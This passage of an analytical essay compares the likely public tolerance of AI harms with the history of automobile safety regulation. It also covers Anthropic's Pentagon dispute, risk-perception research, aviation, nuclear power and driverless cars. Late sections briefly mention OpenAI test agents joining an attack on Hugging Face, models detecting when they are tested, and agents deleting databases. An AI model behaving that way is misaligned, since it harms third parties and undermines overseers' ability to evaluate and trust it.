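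He refused in the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, which had been a limit on its own pace. But the company kept two limits on use that an important customer wanted removed.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk," a designation meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage or spy on the military. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

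Atlas Daily describes that deal as leaving broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI maintained that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After public criticism, it amended the agreement to make the surveillance limit more explicit.

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The label was more dangerous because military contractors might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued and told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

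In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably retaliated illegally against Anthropic for its public criticism. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. That decision left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts, though it could still work with other agencies.

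The first four steps of the argument about competition held in this dispute. The limits removed options that the government valued as a customer, the government noticed and turned to a rival, and Anthropic lost business. The fifth step failed because Anthropic kept the limits. The government could also apply more pressure than a customer normally can, since it could threaten Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as cancel its own contract.

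Some of the public rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, and within days Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Publicity alone could explain some of those downloads, and free users bring in little money. OpenAI won the contract, but under criticism it then moved closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance, much as Amodei's idea of a race to the top would predict.

### Restrictions and revenue

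Anthropic, which is well known for its restrictions, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. If restrictions drove customers away on a large scale, Anthropic should be among the first companies to suffer.

Revenue also grew after the dispute with the Pentagon, by about 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the government imposed its penalties, and by about 47% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The court in California had blocked part of the penalties by then, so this growth doesn't show how the full penalties would have affected revenue.

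A developer known for its restrictions can therefore gain customers very quickly. But Anthropic might have grown even faster without some of its limits. If those limits cost it 5% of its third-quarter revenue, it would have earned about $17.9 billion without them, a nearly thirteenfold rise instead of a twelvefold one. Nobody could detect that difference from the totals. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he does not quantify the loss.

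The slower growth in the third quarter is also inconclusive. Anthropic stopped developing new features for part of the summer, which may have reduced its sales. It also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A company that pays extra for computing power at short notice probably has more demand than it can easily meet.

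The quality of Anthropic's models may explain much of its growth. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, and a business that wants the best coding agent has little reason to care about a bioweapons filter that its programmers never trigger. Some customers may also choose Claude because they trust it with their data. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models with different limits, sold at the same price.

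## How the automobile was adopted despite its deaths

Society accepted the automobile but also restricted it. Governments limited self-propelled vehicles before cars existed, and over the following century they dropped some limits and kept many others. The limits they kept mostly let drivers go where they wanted at a useful speed.

### Walking pace in Britain

In 1834 a steam coach was carrying passengers in London at 15 to 20 mph, according to Solicitors Journal. Parliament limited such vehicles to 10 mph in 1861, and the Locomotive Act of 1865 cut the limit to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns. The act also required a crew of three, according to *1865 Locomotive Act* on Grace's Guide. One of them walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people on horseback and keep the vehicle to walking pace. Safety was one motive for the act, but Kyprianou writes on an Open University law blog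 that the stagecoach and railway industries had also lobbied for it to protect themselves from competition.

Parliament wrote these rules for heavy steam engines. They removed nearly all of a car's value, since a ten-mile trip at 4 mph takes two and a half hours, about as long as walking. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, not in 1896 as is popularly believed, according to Motor Sport Magazine. But the speed limits remained, and a man still had to walk at least 20 yards ahead, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*.

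In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from all these rules and gave them a limit of 14 mph, which local authorities could lower. The ten-mile trip could now take 43 minutes. Parliament continued to restrict cars, and in 1903 it set a national speed limit of 20 mph and required owners to register their cars, according to *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits.

### Cincinnati's vote on speed governors

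The first American limits were milder. In 1901 Connecticut became the first state to pass a speed limit specifically for motor vehicles, 12 mph in cities and 15 mph in the country (This Day in Automotive History, *Slow down you crazy kids*). But the number of cars grew quickly, and so did deaths. *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), lists 36 deaths in 1900 and 17,870 in 1923.

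Many people thought the streets belonged to pedestrians. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, the historian Peter Norton quotes a New York judge who said in 1923 that nobody had "any inherent right to run an automobile at all." Juries usually sided with pedestrians, and so did most newspapers. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity about casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions."

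In 1923, Cincinnati came close to requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would prevent it from going faster than 25 mph. Residents angry about the number of children killed by cars had put the measure on the ballot. A governor is much stricter than a speed limit, which can vary from road to road and which a driver can break in an emergency. A governor set at 25 mph limits the car everywhere, including on an empty highway outside the city.

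The motor industry campaigned hard against the measure (Planetizen, *Traffic Fatalities*), and voters rejected it. Norton (2008) argues in *Fighting Traffic* that cities then rebuilt their streets, socially and physically, to suit cars. Carmakers, motor clubs and their allies worked to change laws, customs and engineering standards. By 1930 they had largely succeeded, and cities restricted pedestrians' use of the street.

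Norton concludes that this was neither a natural result of technical progress nor the choice of a democratic majority. The campaign mattered, but so did the spread of car ownership. Registered vehicles rose from 9.2 million in 1920 to 26.7 million in 1930, according to the FHWA. Each year more voters would have had a speed governor in their own car, so the industry was appealing to a growing group who already had a reason to agree with it.

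### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford tried to sell safety with its 1956 cars, though no law required it. The cars came with stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Buyers could add seat belts and interior padding for $25. Ronan (1979) reports in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

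Chevrolet, General Motors' main brand, soon pulled ahead of Ford in sales. In January 1956 Ford's management ordered less emphasis on safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

Ronan disputes this conclusion. Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5% that year, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet also had an advantage unrelated to safety, because it had restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own.

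Ford's customers bought the optional safety equipment in large numbers. About 45% ordered padding, compared with 25% who ordered an automatic transmission in the first year Ford offered one. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though Ronan also gives a count of about one in nine. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that buckle makers used to supplying about 50 a month suddenly had orders for 1,000 a day.

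Much of this evidence came from Ford, which had reason to defend its campaign, and most buyers still went without belts. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* offers a more modest reading, that Ford neither gained nor lost ground to Chevrolet and most buyers took little notice. The sales figures fit this reading better than the view that the campaign greatly hurt or helped Ford. Ford also kept the safety equipment after it stopped advertising it.

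Ford executives blamed declining sales for the end of the campaign. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader later said, in an account Ronan repeats, that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes put people off driving and would hurt everyone's sales. For a few months, competition had instead encouraged safety features. General Motors had said it would not offer seat belts, but it began selling them as an option in late 1955, after Ford's campaign started.

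Ronan estimates that the industry's ten-year delay in adopting seat belts caused 200,000 deaths. This is almost certainly far too high. The figure is ten times Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives saved a year, which assumes that every vehicle had belts immediately and everyone wore them. In the early 1970s, only about a quarter of drivers wore belts in cars that had no reminder. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 50,000 deaths, even assuming every car had belts immediately.

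### The 1966 federal safety law

Between 1961 and 1966, annual deaths on American roads rose from 36,285 to 50,894. Deaths per mile also rose, after falling for most of the previous three decades. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the design of cars for many of these deaths, came out on November 30, 1965, according to The Truth About Cars' *Two Coincidental Anniversaries* (2015). Doctors had been making a similar case for years. At a 1955 American Medical Association meeting, a delegate called for federal safety standards.

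Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. It authorized the government to set safety standards and prohibited the sale of new cars that didn't meet them. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, padded instrument panels, brakes with a backup system and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash among the early requirements. Ford had offered features similar to several of these a decade earlier.

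The law removed a disadvantage that Ford had faced. A seat belt cost a carmaker about $5 in 1956, so five belts added about $25 per car. A company that installed them when its rivals didn't had to raise its price or accept a lower profit. Once every company had to install them, none could gain an advantage by leaving them out.

### The car that would not start

Most people didn't wear the new belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the federal standards, wanted cars to protect people automatically, for example with airbags. When the industry was slow to provide automatic protection, the agency required 1974 models without it to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had sat down and pulled out or fastened their belts.

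The interlock raised seat belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report on ways to increase belt use, describes a study of drivers at 138 sites. In 1974 cars with the interlock, 59% of drivers were wearing belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. A later study in 19 cities found a similar difference, 67% compared with 28%.

Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock, and many disconnected it. By March 1974 someone was selling a device to defeat it, as a letter from NHTSA's chief counsel shows (Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*). An editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet called the interlock "overkill" and predicted a backlash. NHTSA had done little testing in advance. In the one study it funded, about a third of the people who drove rental cars with interlocks or reminders said they would disconnect such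 a system in their own car.

Congress prohibited the interlock requirement in October 1974, about 14 months after it took effect. The same law let owners disable the interlocks they already had and gave Congress 60 days to veto any future rule requiring airbags, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*. NHTSA could now require only a brief reminder. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new eight-second reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

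The interlock took very little of a driver's time, since most belts took about two seconds to fasten. The bigger drawback was that it could make the car useless. It also applied when a driver only wanted to let the engine idle or move the car a few yards. Even much later, when most Americans wore belts, more than 80% of participants in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) favored better reminders, but only 32% favored an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

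### Restrictions that lasted

Ten years after the interlock, states began to require people to wear belts. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the secretary of transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, such as airbags, starting with 1987 models. But she said the government might drop the requirement if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989, so carmakers lobbied for belt laws to avoid installing airbags. The states didn't meet the condition, and drivers eventually got both belt laws and airbags.

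By 1992 belt laws covered 93% of the population. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study for NHTSA, estimates that safety equipment saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988. Most of this increase came from people starting to wear belts that had been in their cars for years.

The first cars to meet Dole's rule mostly had belts that moved into place by themselves. These were awkward and unreliable, and many also needed a separate lap belt, which people forgot to fasten. Carmakers soon switched to airbags, which require nothing of the driver. Electronic stability control, standard on all new cars by the 2012 model year, also works automatically. It detects when a car is about to skid and brakes individual wheels to keep it on course.

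Kahane estimates the lives that each measure saved by starting with the people who died in modern cars and working out how many more would have died without the equipment. Suppose 1,000 drivers would have died in frontal crashes in cars built to 1960 standards:

1. Steering columns that absorb energy cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879.
2. Seat belts cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510.
3. Airbags cut the remainder by 25.3%, to 381.

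Kahane estimates that these three together saved 619 lives in 2012. Calculating their effects in a different order would give the same total but divide it differently among them.

| Measure | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 |
| Side-impact protection, including side airbags | 1,512 |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 |
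| Other equipment | 3,925 |
| Total | 27,621 |

Only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had stability control that year, so its effect was still growing. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts saved more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

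The measures that lasted interfered little with what people wanted from a car. Airbags and crash standards made cars more expensive but didn't make trips longer. A belt law requires the same two seconds of effort as the interlock, but someone who ignores it can still drive and risks only a fine. The walking-pace rule and the governor would have taken away much of a car's speed.

They also applied to every carmaker or, like belt laws, to drivers of any car. This kept companies from gaining an advantage by offering less protection, but unpopular rules could still be repealed. The interlock was also required across the industry. The 55 mph speed limit was in effect a national requirement too, because Congress introduced it during the oil crisis of the 1970s by threatening to withhold highway money from states with higher limits. Deaths fell by 16% from 1973 to 1974, while miles driven fell by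 only 2.5%, although the fuel shortage may have changed how and when people drove. Congress repealed the limit in 1995.

Finally, the safety measures that lasted had benefits people could see, though often not right away. Crash researchers had good evidence for seat belts by 1955, decades before most Americans wore them. A driver may never notice stability control working, but regulators can see its benefit by comparing crashes in cars with and without it.

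Those benefits went overwhelmingly to people inside cars. Of the 27,621 lives that Kahane estimated were saved in 2012, only 103 were those of pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. In 2025 cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high even though total road deaths fell, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026). The Cincinnati measure, by contrast, would have slowed drivers down largely to protect people on foot.

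### Why the death rate fell but the total stayed high

In 1923, about 21 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 2024 that rate had fallen 94%, to 1.19, but the yearly number of deaths had more than doubled. These figures are from FHWA, except the 2025 estimate, which is from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
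|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 2,247 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | about 3,330 | 1.10 |

Other official and semi-official counts differ somewhat but show the same trend. For example, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a rate of 18.65 for 1923, the first year in its series of deaths per mile.

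In its latest figures, NHTSA estimates that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. The death rate fell from 1.05 to 1.02. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) describes this as the lowest rate since 2014. This rate is not directly comparable with the yearly rates in the table, because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

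Total deaths stayed high because Americans drove so much more. From 1923 to 2024, deaths per mile driven fell by a factor of about 18, but miles driven rose almost 39-fold, so total deaths rose to about 2.2 times the 1923 figure. At the 1923 rate, the driving done in 2024 would have killed about 692,000 people, though Americans would hardly have driven that much if it had been so dangerous.

Safer cars explain only part of the fall in the death rate. Kahane finds that deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. Vehicle safety equipment and greater use of seat belts reduced the risk by 56%. All other factors, including better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and changes in who was driving, reduced it by 57%. The two effects multiply, so the remaining risk was 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19% of the 1960 level.

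The death rate had already fallen by three-quarters between 1923 and 1960, before there were any federal standards for cars, so federal regulation can't explain the whole decline. But Kahane's estimates suggest that without safety equipment, 49,214 people in cars and light trucks would have died in 2012 instead of 21,696.

### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the early safety rules had saved no lives overall. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention. If safety equipment cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20%, a 25% increase in crashes would cancel the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Pedestrians would be worse off because they face the extra crashes without a belt or a padded dashboard.

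*Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" after safety rules took effect. Critics questioned the method and the size of the effect. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but concluded that the direct benefits of the equipment seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign of the effect.

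The question remained open after that. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some riskier driving, but had relied on national or state totals, which can't show how individual drivers respond. They followed individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes did not significantly reduce collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that people were using the extra safety to drive faster. The result covers only those two devices, so it doesn't show that belts or stronger steering columns failed.

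Kahane's method estimates how many people survived crashes because of their cars' equipment, but it can't count crashes that happened only because drivers felt safer. If there were many such crashes, his estimate of 613,501 lives saved is too high. Still, people would have to crash more than twice as often to cancel a reduction in risk of more than half.

Peltzman has since called the 1975 research "a primitive piece of work." In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the basic theory and that the argument is about how large the effect is in each case. He also says he never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

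## Whether the automobile comparison holds for AI

Cars killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, and almost nobody proposes banning them. Americans also rejected two devices that would have made cars safer but less convenient, Cincinnati's speed governor and the 1974 seat belt interlock. According to the comparison, people who accept so many deaths to get around will also accept AI's harms for benefits that may be even larger, and will turn against limits that make it less useful.

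The automobile comparison is a prediction about what people will tolerate, so it could be right even if they ought to demand more. Its main strength is that it is based on a century of behavior rather than on what people say about risk.

Two people who have compared AI with cars drew a different lesson. In a July 2023 essay on the risks of AI, Bill Gates pointed out that people didn't ban cars after the first crashes, but adopted speed limits, safety standards, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that AI companies should not police themselves and that regulators should set limits where AI is clearly dangerous. But she calls it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI, or even a pause.

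### What people tolerate and what they approve of

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr turned this kind of reasoning into a method. He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so accident records would show how much risk people consider acceptable. For each activity, he estimated the risk of death per hour and the yearly benefit per person in dollars, then looked for a relationship between the two.

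In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarize two of Starr's findings. The risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people also accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

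Starr thought the risk of driving probably reflected "a true societal judgement," because a large share of the population drove or rode in cars. Otway and Cohen quote this remark in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), then show that the numbers behind the method are fragile. When they fitted curves to Starr's own data, risk rose with about the second power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so the data gave no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

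Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit. The estimated benefit of electricity was about $1,000 or $100 a person, depending on the method. Otway and Cohen also point out that Americans' real incomes rose about fourfold as car travel spread. People may have started driving because they could afford a car rather than because the risk had fallen to a level they accepted.

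Starr counted motor vehicles among the involuntary risks. Someone who needs a car to get to work has not chosen the danger the way a skier has. Their behavior shows that driving is better than the available alternatives, but not that the risk is acceptable.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, to judge the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if further safety wasn't worth the restrictions needed to achieve it. Even so, participants judged the activity too risky in half of cases and the risk about right in only 40%.

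Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans surveyed online in 2013. This group was more content, judging the risk acceptable 66% of the time and too high 26% of the time. But on average they wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer. With the same amount of driving, that would have cut the 32,744 US road deaths of 2014 to between 4,100 and 7,000.

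Those averages are unreliable, because the same small group wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer and was satisfied with the risk from handguns, which it rated the most dangerous item on the list. People surveyed could also ask for safer cars without accepting any inconvenience, and drivers who had to put up with the interlock were much less enthusiastic about safety. Starr's method therefore probably overstates how much people approve of a risk, while surveys probably overstate how much inconvenience they would accept to reduce it.

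Slovic and colleagues found that people's tolerance of a risk also depends on whether they can control it, whether it is familiar and whether it could kill many people at once. In the 2013 survey, people rated cars very differently from nuclear power on several of these qualities.

| Average rating, from 1 (low) to 7 (high) | Cars | Airlines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People face the risk involuntarily | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
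| A person's own skill or care can prevent harm | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| It can kill many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| People dread it | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

### Which AI harms resemble car crashes

Only some of the harms AI can do have the qualities that made car crashes tolerable. A programmer who lets an agent change files without asking accepts some risk in return for speed, much as a driver does, and bears the loss if the agent deletes their own work. The people Grok undressed in photographs were more like pedestrians, since they hadn't chosen the risk and got nothing in return. A pathogen engineered with AI's help would be worse still, because it could reach people who had never used AI and had no way to avoid the danger.

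Society kept cars even though they kill people who didn't choose the risk, such as pedestrians, so this kind of harm doesn't guarantee strict limits. But most pedestrians also ride in cars or buses and share the benefits of motor traffic, whereas the victims of a pathogen made with AI's help might not share the benefits of AI.

Car crashes are also mostly separate events, which makes the yearly total predictable. Suppose each of a million cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that kills one person in a given year. If the crashes are independent, about 100 people will die, and the total will almost always be between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all the cars share a hidden flaw, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making them all crash. The average is still 100 deaths a year, but a million people die in about one year in 10,000 and nobody dies in the others.

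Copies of an AI model share their flaws, so their failures are less independent than those of human drivers. Cummings describes a motorist trapped among 20 driverless cars that had all lost contact with their control center. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A bad update to a chatbot can also mislead many users at once, but this is less dangerous because each user decides separately what to do with the answer.

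Shared software also has an advantage, since a company can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. The driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software in its whole fleet in December 2025 after some of its cars drove past stopped school buses.

The damage from a car crash is also limited in practice, since a single crash rarely kills more than a few dozen people. An AI agent that wrecks one company's records does limited damage too. But an engineered pathogen could keep spreading after its release, and people might never recover from losing control of a powerful AI system.

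In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero. They expect an AI system that took its instructions dangerously literally to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

That is a good reason to expect companies to catch obvious failures early. It is less convincing for a model that can tell when it is being tested, a problem Anthropic's risk report acknowledges. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. For biological weapons, they would rely mainly on screening purchases of the necessary materials instead of restricting models, but if that screening failed, the damage would still have no clear limit.

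Society also had time to learn from car crashes. Deaths per mile fell by 94% in about a century, while engineers, doctors and officials studied accidents that were each small. Developers can learn from ordinary AI errors in the same way, and much faster, because they have records of what their systems did. However, they replace their models every few months, so some of what they learn about one may not apply to the next.

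A failure can teach people a lot without killing anyone. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths but greatly affected the nuclear industry. They suggest that an accident's effect on society depends partly on what it reveals about future trouble. The Hugging Face attack, which also hurt nobody, helped persuade OpenAI to pause some of its training. People would have to learn how to prevent an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control from near misses like these, because it could be too late to learn after the first full failure.

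It is usually easy to work out who caused a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms that choose which posts people see have done. Some AI harms are as easy to trace as crashes. An agent that deletes a database, for example, usually leaves a log of what it did. A chatbot's effect on someone's mental health over several months is closer to the social media case. A terrorist who got help with one step of making a weapon might also leave nothing to connect the attack with the model.

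Insurance works best for losses that are numerous, separate and limited. An insurer of the million independent cars could charge enough to cover about 100 deaths a year, plus a margin for bad years. If the cars shared the hidden flaw, the insurer might collect premiums for centuries before a single day's claims bankrupted it. Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when it capped the nuclear industry's liability because private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. An insurer could probably cover a coding agent's mistakes much as it covers car crashes, but not an AI-assisted pandemic.

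### Aviation and nuclear power

Airlines show that people will use a dangerous technology under very strict limits. According to an old article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Americans from 1982 through 1986 were 70 times as likely to die on a car trip as on a scheduled flight over the same route. Regulators approve each aircraft design, license pilots and restrict how long crews can work. Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation among the industries in which companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear more of the cost of accidents.

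Regulators can also ground an aircraft model already in service. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the United States grounded the model for 20 months. About as many people died on American roads every three or four days. Competition had still affected safety, since Boeing had developed the MAX under pressure to catch up with a new Airbus. But regulators did not lift the grounding quickly, despite that pressure and Boeing's enormous losses.

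Passengers have good reason to want these limits, because they can't fly the plane or judge its condition, and one crash can kill everyone on board. The limits make flying more expensive but leave its main benefit, speed, almost intact, so air travel could keep growing.

Nuclear power also kept its strict limits, but it grew much less. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the local effects of accidents caused a backlash in many countries, which people generally think severely held the technology back. Growth also slowed for economic reasons. American utilities had begun canceling reactors before Three Mile Island because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing slowly.

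One likely reason for the difference is that nuclear power had closer substitutes. Nothing else carries people across an ocean in a few hours, but electricity from a coal plant works just as well as electricity from a reactor. This made nuclear power easy to give up, even where the replacement was coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity through air pollution. A single AI developer that adopts strict limits is more like a nuclear plant than an airline, because customers can get nearly the same service from a rival.

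### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are the most direct test of the comparison, because they are AI systems that cause harm by crashing. So far, people have tolerated much less harm from them than from human drivers.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, saying that its cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. At the time, human drivers were killing more than 100 people a day in the United States without prompting calls to ban human driving.

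Cruise's cars had already failed in other ways. Cummings describes one that stopped in the middle of a left turn and was hit by an oncoming car, and another that ran into the back of a bus. Cruise cars also drove through active firefighting scenes. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had some similar problems with emergency crews but kept expanding. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver.

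Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82%, and 55 fewer that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%. The latter figures imply about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. With so few crashes, three more would have lowered the reduction to about 90%.

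An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 through 2024, and that Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of them, Austin. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that Waymo drives only on city roads it has mapped in advance, so its record may not carry over to other roads.

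It is much harder to show that driverless cars cause fewer deaths, because deaths are rare. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without a death is about e^(−rN), which falls below 5% when rN is greater than 3. The US rate in 2024 was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the US rate. Each death would increase the distance needed.

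People disagree about what to do in the meantime. Schneier's December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two opposing arguments, both of which draw on medical trials. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works overwhelmingly well, and that cities should likewise expand driverless cars quickly. An author of the book *Driving Intelligence* replied, in effect, that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. A drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial of a cancer drug by saying people die of cancer anyway.

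Slotkin's argument is stronger on the numbers, because a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and it can continue even if some patients taking the drug die. But trial patients have agreed to take part, while pedestrians near a driverless car have not. Schneier, a security expert, finds both arguments compelling and expects attitudes to change as people get more experience with deaths caused by AI.

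Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped decide which driverless car companies succeeded. They describe Waymo as cautious and open about its safety record, and Cruise as more aggressive. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless car unit. Tesla has also been aggressive, but it was too early to tell how much this would hurt the company.

The comparison covers only four companies, and they differed in other ways. Waymo had a long head start and a very rich parent company, so caution may not explain its success. The comparison is better evidence that strict limits need not prevent rapid growth. Waymo's cars obey speed limits and stay within approved areas, but they still take passengers where they want to go. The threat of losing a permit also gave every company a reason to be careful. That threat was credible because the crashes happened in public and the state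 knew whose cars were involved. When someone misuses a chatbot, the misuse may not be public, and the state may not know which company's chatbot was involved.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that driverless cars are part of a wider pattern: safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to predict how a more complex model will behave in every situation.

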